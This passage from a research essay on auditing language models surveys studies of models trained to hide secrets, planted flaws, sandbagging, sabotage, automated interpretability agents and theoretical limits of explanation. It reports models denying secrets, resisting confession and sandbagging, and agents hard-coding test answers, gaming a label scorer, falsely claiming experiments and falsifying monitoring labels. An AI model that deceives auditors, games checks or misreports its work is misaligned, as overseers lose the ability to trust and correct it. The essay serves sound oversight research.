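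In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed an instruction written in code, and the third assumed the user was a woman or, in another version, a man. A small language model then tried to guess the secret.

When the auditor questioned the models directly, black-box methods worked best. In one, the auditor supplies the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. In another, the model writes the user's message. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of model, but the secret word was harder to extract.

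White-box methods also helped with those two kinds of model, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its internal activity may contain nothing about the secret at that point. White-box methods did better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret. An auditor using these methods therefore has to choose carefully when to examine the model's activity.

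She also has to choose which features to read. Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature f by

score(f) = average activity of f × log(1/d_f),

where d_f is the share of a large body of text on which f is active. Suppose one feature is active on half of all tokens and has an average activity of 5 in the conversation under study. It scores 5 × log 2 ≈ 3.5. Another is active on one token in 1,000 and has an average activity of 2, so it scores 2 × log 1,000 ≈ 13.8 and comes first. A ranking like this spares the auditor most of a dictionary's labels, but the researchers still gave their auditor as many as 200 for one conversation. A person who spent a minute on each would need more than three hours.

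In a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter model, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They made four versions of each, 56 models in all, by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. Their auditor, a language model, made ten guesses about each model, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

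| What the auditor could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Also many messages written as the user | 53.2% |
| Also many replies with supplied first words | 51.6% |
| Also changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Only the last of the additional tools is white-box. It did harm because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor then followed false leads. Other white-box tools did better, but their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

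Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped greatly in one case. Without them, the auditor discovered in only one of 16 attempts that one model argued against AI regulation. With autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government to guide its questions, it succeeded in eight. But two of the black-box tools raised the figure to 15.

Questioning a model therefore seems to work better than examining its internals, at least with present tools and a language model as auditor. A person who knows the tools well might use them better. In the UK game, however, the probe gave better evidence than questioning did. The models there had learned to give convincing answers, and black-box methods rely on answers that reveal the flaw. An auditor who expects deception therefore has more reason to examine a model's internals than one who is checking for bad habits.

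### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant it by further training a finished model on data that is almost entirely about the flaw, which can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. The black-box results have a similar weakness. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, and may have succeeded partly because it led them to reproduce similar documents.

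Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by planting three harmless quirks in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily white-box methods found the quirk should then come mostly from how it was planted.

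One method, the activation oracle, uses a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the quirk in 41.1% of tests on average across the trained versions, but in only 10.8% when the researchers had added the quirk during a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. For models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers, the average was 16.3%. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

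The best results also required comparing the altered model with the original, and an auditor of a new commercial model may have no harmless earlier version to compare it with. The models in this study were small and their quirks trivial, so the exact figures may not apply to more capable models with more serious flaws.

Researchers who plant flaws have tried to answer the objection. Cywiński and colleagues noticed that white-box methods worked unrealistically well in an early version of their study, so they retrained two kinds of model with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material. Szablewski and colleagues doubt that this works reliably. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated material, the activation oracle's success fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends training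 models to meet several measures of realism at once. It found that these measures correlate with how easily auditors find the flaw, but it does not show that one causes the other.

Planted flaws can also be unrealistically hard to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging into the models directly, so the models did not have to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning. But the researchers warn that such a model might also resist the single-example training that exposed Cedar.

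The evidence suggests that planted flaws are more often too easy than too hard for white-box methods to find, so even these methods' modest scores may overstate how well they would find natural flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. Real audits do miss things. For example, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, noted some minor misbehaviour in a Claude model that Anthropic's own assessment had not caught.

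### One reviewer or three

Most of the people in these games worked in teams, so the results say little about what each person would have found alone. We can still calculate how much a second or third reviewer ought to help. Suppose a reviewer finds a certain flaw with probability 0.6. She misses it with probability 0.4, and three reviewers who work independently all miss it with probability

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064.

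At least one of the reviewers finds the flaw with probability 0.936. But adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags a harmless model with probability 0.2, the results depend on how many must agree before the audit counts as a warning.

| Rule | Finds the flaw | Flags a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Any of three is enough | 0.936 | 0.488 |
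| At least two of three must agree | 0.648 | 0.104 |

Three reviewers who have to agree find only slightly more flaws than one does, though they raise about half as many false alarms. They could do better by checking each warning, because a reviewer who has found a flaw can often show the others the evidence, as Bowman could with the disabled monitor.

These figures assume that one reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with another's, which is unlikely if they use the same tools. Suppose all three rely on one sparse autoencoder, and the chance that its dictionary contains a feature for the flaw is two in three. If the feature is there, each reviewer notices it with probability 0.9. If it isn't, nobody finds the flaw. Each reviewer's chance is still 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, but the chance that all three miss the flaw is now

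1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.334.

That is more than five times the figure for independent reviewers, and adding reviewers cannot bring it below one in three. A separately trained autoencoder would help more than another reviewer, because two training runs often produce different features.

Members of the UK blue team shared tools and expectations about the models. One automated tool for reading transcripts flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as suspiciously close to 50%, and as possibly chosen to look neither weak nor strong. Three people who read that report would not have formed independent opinions, because they would have shared the same bad evidence.

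A reviewer who always succeeded at these games would still not meet the one-person standard. The players know that somebody may have planted a flaw, and often what kind to look for. They can stop once they find it, while an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know how many flaws it has. If there were ten and she found each independently with probability 0.6, her chance of finding them all would be 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006. The people who plant the flaws don't know all of the model's flaws either. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their auditor may find bad behaviour that was already in the original model, and the scoring would count that finding as a wrong answer.

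## Can AI systems do the reading for the reviewer?

Bowman could judge five models in two hours because an automated agent had already questioned them and scored the conversations. AI systems could take over much more of an audit by labelling a model's features, tracing its circuits and looking for bad behaviour, leaving one person to read a summary. Reading every feature label for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take a reviewer 250 working years, but she could read a long summary in an afternoon.

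Interpretability is well suited to automation. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls it a "dream problem" for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Most experiments need only a model and a computer, and an agent can test many claims by switching off part of the model and seeing what changes.

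### How a language model labels a feature

The usual way to label a feature is to show a language model passages on which the feature is active and ask what they have in common. Delphi, a program from the research group EleutherAI, does this and then scores the label in two ways. For the detection score, a language model reads the label and predicts which sentences activate the feature. For the fuzzing score, it sees sentences with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. Random guessing would be right half the time.

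Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B by hand and rejected 19 of them. Seven labels were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates the feature, although the words the feature makes the model more likely to write would describe it better. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or too long, and one of these used 89 words when 14 would have been enough.

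They then compared Delphi with an agent that could test its own hypotheses and with human experts who could try out prompts and change a feature's activity. The table shows the average scores for 27 features.

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human labels were the best of the three despite their low scores. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to show a clear pattern, but more than 98% of its activity is weaker and much less orderly. A label that covers the weaker cases needs qualifications, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the language model that scored the labels, had trouble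 applying them.

This was a small study, and the two researchers judged the labels by their own criteria. A more capable scorer might also handle qualifications better. But if the researchers are right, the scores favour labels that leave out exceptions, which an auditor often needs to know. The agent also learned to write for the scorer. In one case it reworded a label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without running any more tests.

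A detection score of 85% is also less useful when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of sentences, and a reviewer who relies on its label is right 85% of the time, whether or not the feature is active. In 10,000 sentences, she would correctly flag 85 of the 100 where the feature is active and wrongly flag 1,485 of the 9,900 where it is not. Only 85 of the 1,570 sentences she flagged, or about 5%, would be right.

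A plausible label doesn't show that the model has learned anything. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which automatic labelling produced plausible labels for models whose weights were still random. The paper recommends running the same method on a random model for comparison and testing the effect of changing the labelled feature.

Newer systems include some of these tests. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature and tests them against each other with prompts written for the purpose. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so labelling Haiku's 30 million features would cost between $12 million and $51 million. A large company could afford that, but the reviewer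 would then need another program to summarise the labels.

### Agents that run the audit

In July 2025, Anthropic introduced three agents for different parts of an audit. One investigates a model freely, using conversation, a search of the training data and interpretability tools. The researchers tested it on the hidden-objective game that three of four human teams had won, and it found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses. When many copies worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

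That is less than one might expect from many copies. If the attempts were independent and the combining agent always recognised a correct answer, four copies would be enough:

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43.

So either the copies tended to make the same mistakes, or correct findings got lost when the agent combined them.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. It holds hundreds of conversations and passes the worrying ones to a person, who still has to read many transcripts.

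Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were essential to winning the hidden-objective game. However, the researchers had also used that game to develop the agent, so the agent may perform better there than elsewhere.

*AuditBench* tested such tools on 56 models, with less favourable results. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The best additional tool, plain-text continuation, raised Haiku's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, but only because a second language model wrote the prompts. When Haiku had to write them itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two thirds of these attempts it never used the tool.

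Some tools also drew the agent's attention away from methods that worked. When the researchers gave it summaries of conversations that another auditing program had held with the model, it asked the model about a third as many questions, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Its success at recognising models that give in to users who are wrong rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 attempts, but its success at recognising models with a strong concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37 out of 64.

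The agent could also fail to use the right evidence when it had it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of inputs and outputs in programming contests, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it the "tool-to-agent gap". On the models hardest to audit, nine of the 12 additional tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

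*Would this change your answer?*, a study from August 2026, offers little support for the idea that a stronger model than Haiku 4.5, which is small, would use the tools better. It looked at odd behaviour that arose naturally, such as a coding mistake a model made because the names of a function's inputs misled it. The researchers edited the prompts, for example by renaming those inputs, and measured whether the behaviour changed. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the results from the original conversation. Some copies could also use a tool that reads the model's internal activity, but they predicted no better than copies that saw only the conversation.

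The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The researchers note that anyone can check these predictions by running the model, whereas auditors mainly use such tools where no check is possible. The tools might do better on more sophisticated behaviour, but until someone shows that they do, the researchers would treat claims about causes based on these tools as only suggestive.

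### What gets lost in a summary

Treutlein and colleagues report that in Bowman's game, the agent's notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of notes into one report and averaged the scores.

An example shows how averaging does this. Suppose an agent rates 1,000 conversations for misconduct on a scale from 1 to 10. A harmless model scores 2 every time. A saboteur scores 2 in 990 conversations and 10 in the other ten, so its average is

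(990 × 2 + 10 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 2.08.

A reviewer would find all the sabotage by reading the ten highest-scoring conversations, but would notice almost nothing from the averages alone. The harmless models in Bowman's game also misbehaved at times. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded on its own if they had compared the saboteurs with a released Claude model, which misbehaves less.

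### Who checks the tools?

In 2020, Filan wanted the method that makes a network transparent, and the method people use to interpret the result, to be either trusted algorithms or machine-learned systems that someone had already made transparent and verified. Today's tools don't meet this condition. A sparse autoencoder is a trained network, and so is the language model that labels its features. The autoencoder's two formulas are easy to understand, but a version with 16,384 features for GPT-2 has about 25 million weights.

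The condition leads to a regress. Before a reviewer can rely on a language model to label features, she has to understand that model. If she uses a second learned system for this, she has to understand that one too. The chain can end only with something she can trust without the help of another learned system. Filan suggested that people first verify a small system with simple tools, then use it to help verify a larger one, and so on. Errors could build up across these stages. If each stage independently had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten stages were sound would be 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

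Developers seem to be moving toward having AI systems read each other's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who says staff have little choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another has produced. But agents sometimes give false accounts of their work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have switched off parts of a model when their code had not done so. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* includes a case in which models falsified labels for AI monitoring.

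A reviewer can avoid part of the regress by letting an AI system search for explanations and then checking them with simple tools. Ordinary code can repeat an experiment that an agent claims to have run, or rerun the calculation in a proof like those that Gross and colleagues wrote about small networks. This division of labour makes sense because Sheshadri and colleagues found that thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than checking it.

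A reviewer who checks only what an agent reports won't see what it left out, so she also has to sample the material it dismissed. If ten of 1,000 dismissed conversations contain sabotage, reading 100 at random gives her about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. The chance drops to 10% if only one conversation contains sabotage.

She could also have different systems check each other. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic says that OpenAI's results helped it learn about limitations in its own models. A system from another company is less likely to share a flaw introduced by the first company's training. But language models learn from much of the same text, so two of them may overlook the same thing. Using copies of one model is riskier. A reader of Anthropic's post on auditing agents asked whether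 a misaligned model would report misalignment in a copy of itself.

A reviewer can measure how well a checker works, without understanding it, by testing it on planted flaws. If an agent finds 42% of hidden objectives, the reviewer knows roughly how much to rely on it in similar cases. Doctors use blood tests on the same basis, often without knowing the chemistry. But unlike a blood test, a language model might behave differently when someone is evaluating it. The flaws in a real model may also differ from planted ones. This approach replaces Filan's condition with a record of past performance, which is probably the best a reviewer can get for large models at present.

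### A checklist for explanations

Lan and colleagues want researchers to agree on standards for judging explanations, whether people or agents produce them. Their opening example is the dispute over networks that learn shuffles. They report that a later paper, by Wilson Wu and others, found both explanations partly correct but impossible to compare directly, because the two groups had run different kinds of experiment. For a claim that a circuit carries out some task, they suggest four tests:

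- The model still does the task when only the circuit is active.
- Changes inside the circuit affect the task, and changes outside it do not.
- The circuit contains nothing that one could remove without harming performance.
- The explanation still holds for other kinds of input.

They also had a language model check written explanations against a longer checklist, marking whether the text contains evidence for each of ten points. In their example, an explanation of how a model completes sentences about Mary and John satisfied eight. The explanation did not show whether other random starting values would lead to the same circuit. It also did not consider ties, where the algorithm that removes unnecessary parts could have removed either of two parts and might have ended up with a different circuit. A reviewer could use this result to ask for the missing experiments.

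However, the language model judges only the text. If an agent falsely writes that it switched off part of a network, that claim may count as evidence on the checklist. An honest explanation can also satisfy every point and still be wrong. In another of the paper's examples, researchers claim to have found the part of a model that recognises urgent heart-attack symptoms. They remove the symptoms from a patient's description and run the model on the edited version, copying in that part's activity from the original run. The model becomes more likely to answer "urgent".

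Suppose that before copying, the model gives a score of 1 to "urgent", 1 to "not urgent" and 2 to everything else it might write. The probability of "urgent" is

e¹ / (e¹ + e¹ + e²) ≈ 21%.

If copying lowers the last score from 2 to 0 and changes nothing else, the probability rises to

e¹ / (e¹ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 42%.

The probability has doubled, but the model still doesn't prefer "urgent" to "not urgent". The auditors in the example find this kind of problem by recalculating the results using the difference between the two scores. None of the ten points covers the choice of measure, so a reviewer who saw only the completed checklist could approve the claim. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want people to verify what agents report.

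### What delegation does to the reviewer

People who have to catch such mistakes may not develop the skills they need if agents do most of the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with software developers who were learning Trio, a Python library. According to Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?*, half of the participants had to use AI and the other half were not allowed to. All of them then took a quiz on what they had learned.

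In Anthropic's account of the study, the AI group scored 50% on average, and the group that wrote the code by hand scored 67%. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores. It was 0.738, which implies a spread of 17 ÷ 0.738 ≈ 23 percentage points. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the hand-coding group would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. A difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 100 such experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

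The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), the part of the quiz closest to auditing. People who handed the whole task to the AI worked somewhat faster but learned less about the library. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of working with the AI, three of which kept people thinking about the problem and preserved their learning.

Goedecke questions the popular view that the study proves AI makes people slower and less intelligent. The study tested how well developers learned one library, and an experienced auditor may lose much less by delegating familiar work. But auditors will often face new models and tools, so they will have to keep learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite the study to support their proposal that auditors test whether developers understand work done by AI. A reviewer could protect her skills by investigating a few cases herself before she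 reads what the agent found.

### What a reader of summaries understands

A reviewer who understands only an agent's summary of a component can't calculate the component's outputs. She can repeat the summary's description of the parts, but she is trusting the agent for anything she hasn't checked herself. One reason for wanting a single person to understand a component was that she wouldn't have to rely on the people who built it, but she still relies on them if they also supplied the agent.

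From the summary, the reviewer may be able to predict roughly what the component will do. She can test this by writing down predictions for new inputs and then running the component on them. Accurate predictions would show that the summary describes the component's usual behaviour well. She would learn less about rare cases, like the nurse who has seen thousands of risk ratings but never the decision tree that produced them.

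Whether the reviewer can confirm a stated property depends on what the AI agent's summary contains. If it includes an input on which the component breaks a rule, she can run the component on that input to confirm the violation. If the agent reports only that it looked for violations and found none, she has learned something about the search but has not confirmed that the component always follows the rule. To confirm that, she would need a proof she can check or a test of every permitted input.

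By these definitions, the reviewer understands at most how the component usually behaves and whichever properties she has checked herself. Even an accurate summary can leave out what matters most. If few patients have asthma, "Patients over 65 and patients who breathe fast are rated high risk" could describe nearly all the ratings that the hospital's tree gives. A reviewer who read only that sentence would not learn that the tree also uses asthma.

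## What does theory say about the limits of explanation?

A reviewer could avoid misleading summaries by asking for a complete description. For a large network, it would usually be far too long to read, and that length alone might seem to rule out auditing by a single reviewer.

### How short can an exact description be?

A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each takes up two megabytes. If every byte were a printed character, this would fill about 670 pages. Anyone who wants a shorter description that still fixes every bit has to find a pattern in the bits, and most strings of bits have none. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions that are more than k bits shorter. Each description fits only one string, so the share of strings that anyone can shorten by more than k bits is less than

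2^(n−k) / 2^n = 2^(−k).

With k = 20, that is less than one string in a million, and saving 20 bits out of 16 million would not help a reader anyway.

Trained weights are not random strings, though. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and for some networks' weights that length is very short. An ARC researcher gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training procedure and a random seed would in principle reproduce all its weights. One person could read that program without learning how AlphaZero chooses a move. For a network that learns from data, the program would also have to contain the data. The digit network's training images take up about 47 megabytes, more than 400 times as much as its weights.

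So a short exact description is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. A long random string has no short exact description, but a reader who knows it is random knows everything important about it. A measure called sophistication accounts for this by counting only the structured part of a string. If ten of the 670 pages described structure and the rest described noise, a reviewer could read only those ten.

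However, the reviewer would need to know that the noise is harmless. An explanation of ARC's ten-parameter network that ignored the tiny difference between two of its weights would describe the network almost perfectly but miss the cause of its errors. The details an explanation can safely omit therefore depend on the question she wants to answer.

### How hard is it to answer a question about a model?

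Some questions take much more work than others, and the amount also depends on the type of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees, linear models and neural networks whose inputs and outputs are all "yes" or "no". They sorted questions about these models into complexity classes, which group problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem:

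- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.
- NP contains yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check that quickly. Finding the evidence may take much longer.
- coNP is the same with "no" in place of "yes".
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could get instant answers to other NP problems.
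- #P contains counting problems, which ask how many pieces of evidence there are.

A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves the complete problems of the last four classes quickly in every case, but nobody has proved this.

A reviewer may ask which inputs were enough to determine the model's answer, whatever the values of the others. The hospital's tree gave a high-risk rating to a 50-year-old without asthma who takes 34 breaths a minute. His lack of asthma and his fast breathing are together enough, because he would be high risk at any age. Neither is enough alone, so the smallest sufficient set has two inputs, although the tree applied three tests to him.

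For a linear model, finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer is in P. Each input raises or lowers the total by a known amount, so a computer can keep the inputs that push hardest towards the answer and check whether it holds when all the others take their least favourable values. Deciding whether k inputs are enough is NP-complete for a decision tree, because each set is easy to check but there may be a huge number of them. For a neural network, the same decision is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, since even checking one set can require trying every combination of the remaining inputs. With 60 remaining binary inputs, there are 2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take about 37 years to try at a billion per second.

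The table gives the classes for this question and three related ones.

| Question about one case | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Are some k inputs enough to settle the answer? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are these particular inputs enough to settle it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
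| Given these inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest produce a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

On these questions, networks are never easier than the other two types, which fits the common view that they are harder to interpret. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. In the last row, linear models are in the same complexity class as networks, but Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, cannot do so for a network. They also found some evidence that depth matters. Under a further assumption, if the weights have a limited number of digits, finding a small change that alters the answer is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

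*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that combine several smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to additive models, such as those used for credit risk.

### The cost of finding a circuit

These questions are all about a model's inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard it is to find the parts inside a network that produce its behaviour. They studied networks made of ordinary layers of neurons, and transformers contain such layers too.

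Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is switched off. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs. Keeping the network shallow does not remove this difficulty. One run is enough to check a proposed circuit on one input, but a circuit that works on every tested input may still fail on others. They think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful in researchers' tests sometimes stop matching the model on new data.

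An easier problem is to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron that it cannot do without. This can be done by switching off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit left just before the change is sufficient, and the last neuron switched off is the one it needs. In a layer of 512 neurons, this takes at most 512 runs, whereas there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible circuits. However, the resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automatic method, which removes components one at a time if doing so does little harm, is really solving this easier problem. That would explain why its circuits often include unnecessary parts.

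### From worst cases to a single audit

None of these results shows that an audit is impossible. NP-complete problems appear to be very hard in some cases, but the auditor's network may not be one of them. Programmers routinely solve large NP-complete problems with software that works well on typical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that a computer can translate the search for a circuit on one input into a form such software accepts. The complexity classes also describe how work grows with the size of the problem, so they don't determine how long any one network would take. The hospital's tree has only eight combinations of answers, and a reviewer could settle every question in the table by listing them. Still, Adolfi and colleagues see little evidence so far that real trained networks are easy cases.

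Accepting an approximate answer does not fully avoid the difficulty. The results also rule out, in the general case, fast methods that find a circuit close to the smallest size or that succeed with high probability. They are less restrictive about another kind of approximation, a circuit whose outputs nearly match the model's. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this kind for future work, and it is probably what most auditors would want.

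The classes also measure a computer's work, not a person's. A reviewer would need twelve days to read a decision tree with a million tests, but a computer can quickly answer three of the table's four questions about it. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions depend on people.

The difference between NP and coNP may be the most useful idea here for an auditor. A single input can prove that a network breaks a rule, but there may be no short proof that it never does. The compact proofs for small transformers and the bounds that Ladner and Althoff verified for replacement networks show that some networks have such a proof, but nobody can promise an auditor one for every sound network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain a flaw that no efficient inspection of its weights would find.

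### Several correct explanations for one behaviour

Even after a reviewer finds a circuit and confirms that it works, it is hard to tell whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour by itself or is one of several mechanisms that produce it together, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal behaviour.

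The same thing happens in larger models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the sentence about Mary and John. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections switched off.

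Removing the first circuit also reduced the model's accuracy to 46%, about chance level, even though about 93% of the second circuit was still in place. A reviewer who had found only the first circuit would have had good reason to call it the explanation, because it passes two of the usual tests: it works alone, and the model fails without it. But the second circuit also passes both tests.

Chen and colleagues then found 20 such circuits, and the more they found, the fewer connections all the circuits shared. They still consider each circuit one of many valid ways to carry out the task. But their search selects connections to get the right answers, and with so many possible combinations, it might assemble a circuit that does the task in a way the full model normally doesn't.

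In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used a much smaller search that could cover every possibility. The work followed up a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which a language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar" but switched to "Simba" when researchers removed 18 neurons. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions of this kind and tested three small language models on those they could answer. For each question he selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activity with values from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases the model then preferred the answer to the first step. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

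Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This was much more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Simple arithmetic would produce a pattern like this. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 points and overwriting any one neuron reduces the lead by one point. Overwriting any four of the 12 neurons is then enough to change the answer, which gives 495 different explanations, and the 12 neurons can be divided into three such groups with no overlap. If the lead is 6.5 points, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. A confident model may therefore appear to have a more unified mechanism only because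 the test was limited to 12 neurons.

Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual tests for the wrong reason. On questions about capital cities, setting these 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular city.

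If several explanations are valid, a lone reviewer has a problem that more skill would not solve. She might find and monitor the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour, but the model could produce the same behaviour through another circuit. She could instead look for a small set of neurons that no sufficient circuit can avoid, but Adolfi and colleagues show that finding such a set is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

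A second reviewer also finds it harder to help. If the two reviewers' accounts disagree, both may have read the model correctly but found different circuits. They may even have found different circuits because they worded their prompts differently. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

Different circuits can still carry out the same general procedure, as McCracken and colleagues argued for the clock and pizza circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to estimate whether two models share an explanation without having to state that explanation. With a reliable test of this kind, an auditor could check whether her account of an old model still applies to a new version. Some audit questions don't depend on having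 a single explanation. For example, a proof that an output never exceeds a legal limit holds regardless of how many circuits produce that output.

### Estimating failures without understanding the model

ARC hopes to use a network's structure to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically, without needing an explanation that a person can follow. In the plan the ARC researcher describes, software would record structure as it forms in the weights during training. These records would improve the estimate, and developers would then train the network further until the estimated risk was acceptably small.

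An example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows why structure could be so valuable. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸,

so testers would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it happen. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately with about three million runs and multiply the results. This depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If all three always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

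ARC's most developed method does not run the network at all. It starts with a description of the possible inputs and works out how the values will be distributed in each layer in turn. Take a neuron that computes 3x + 4y and replaces negative results with zero, where x and y are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is therefore

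5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

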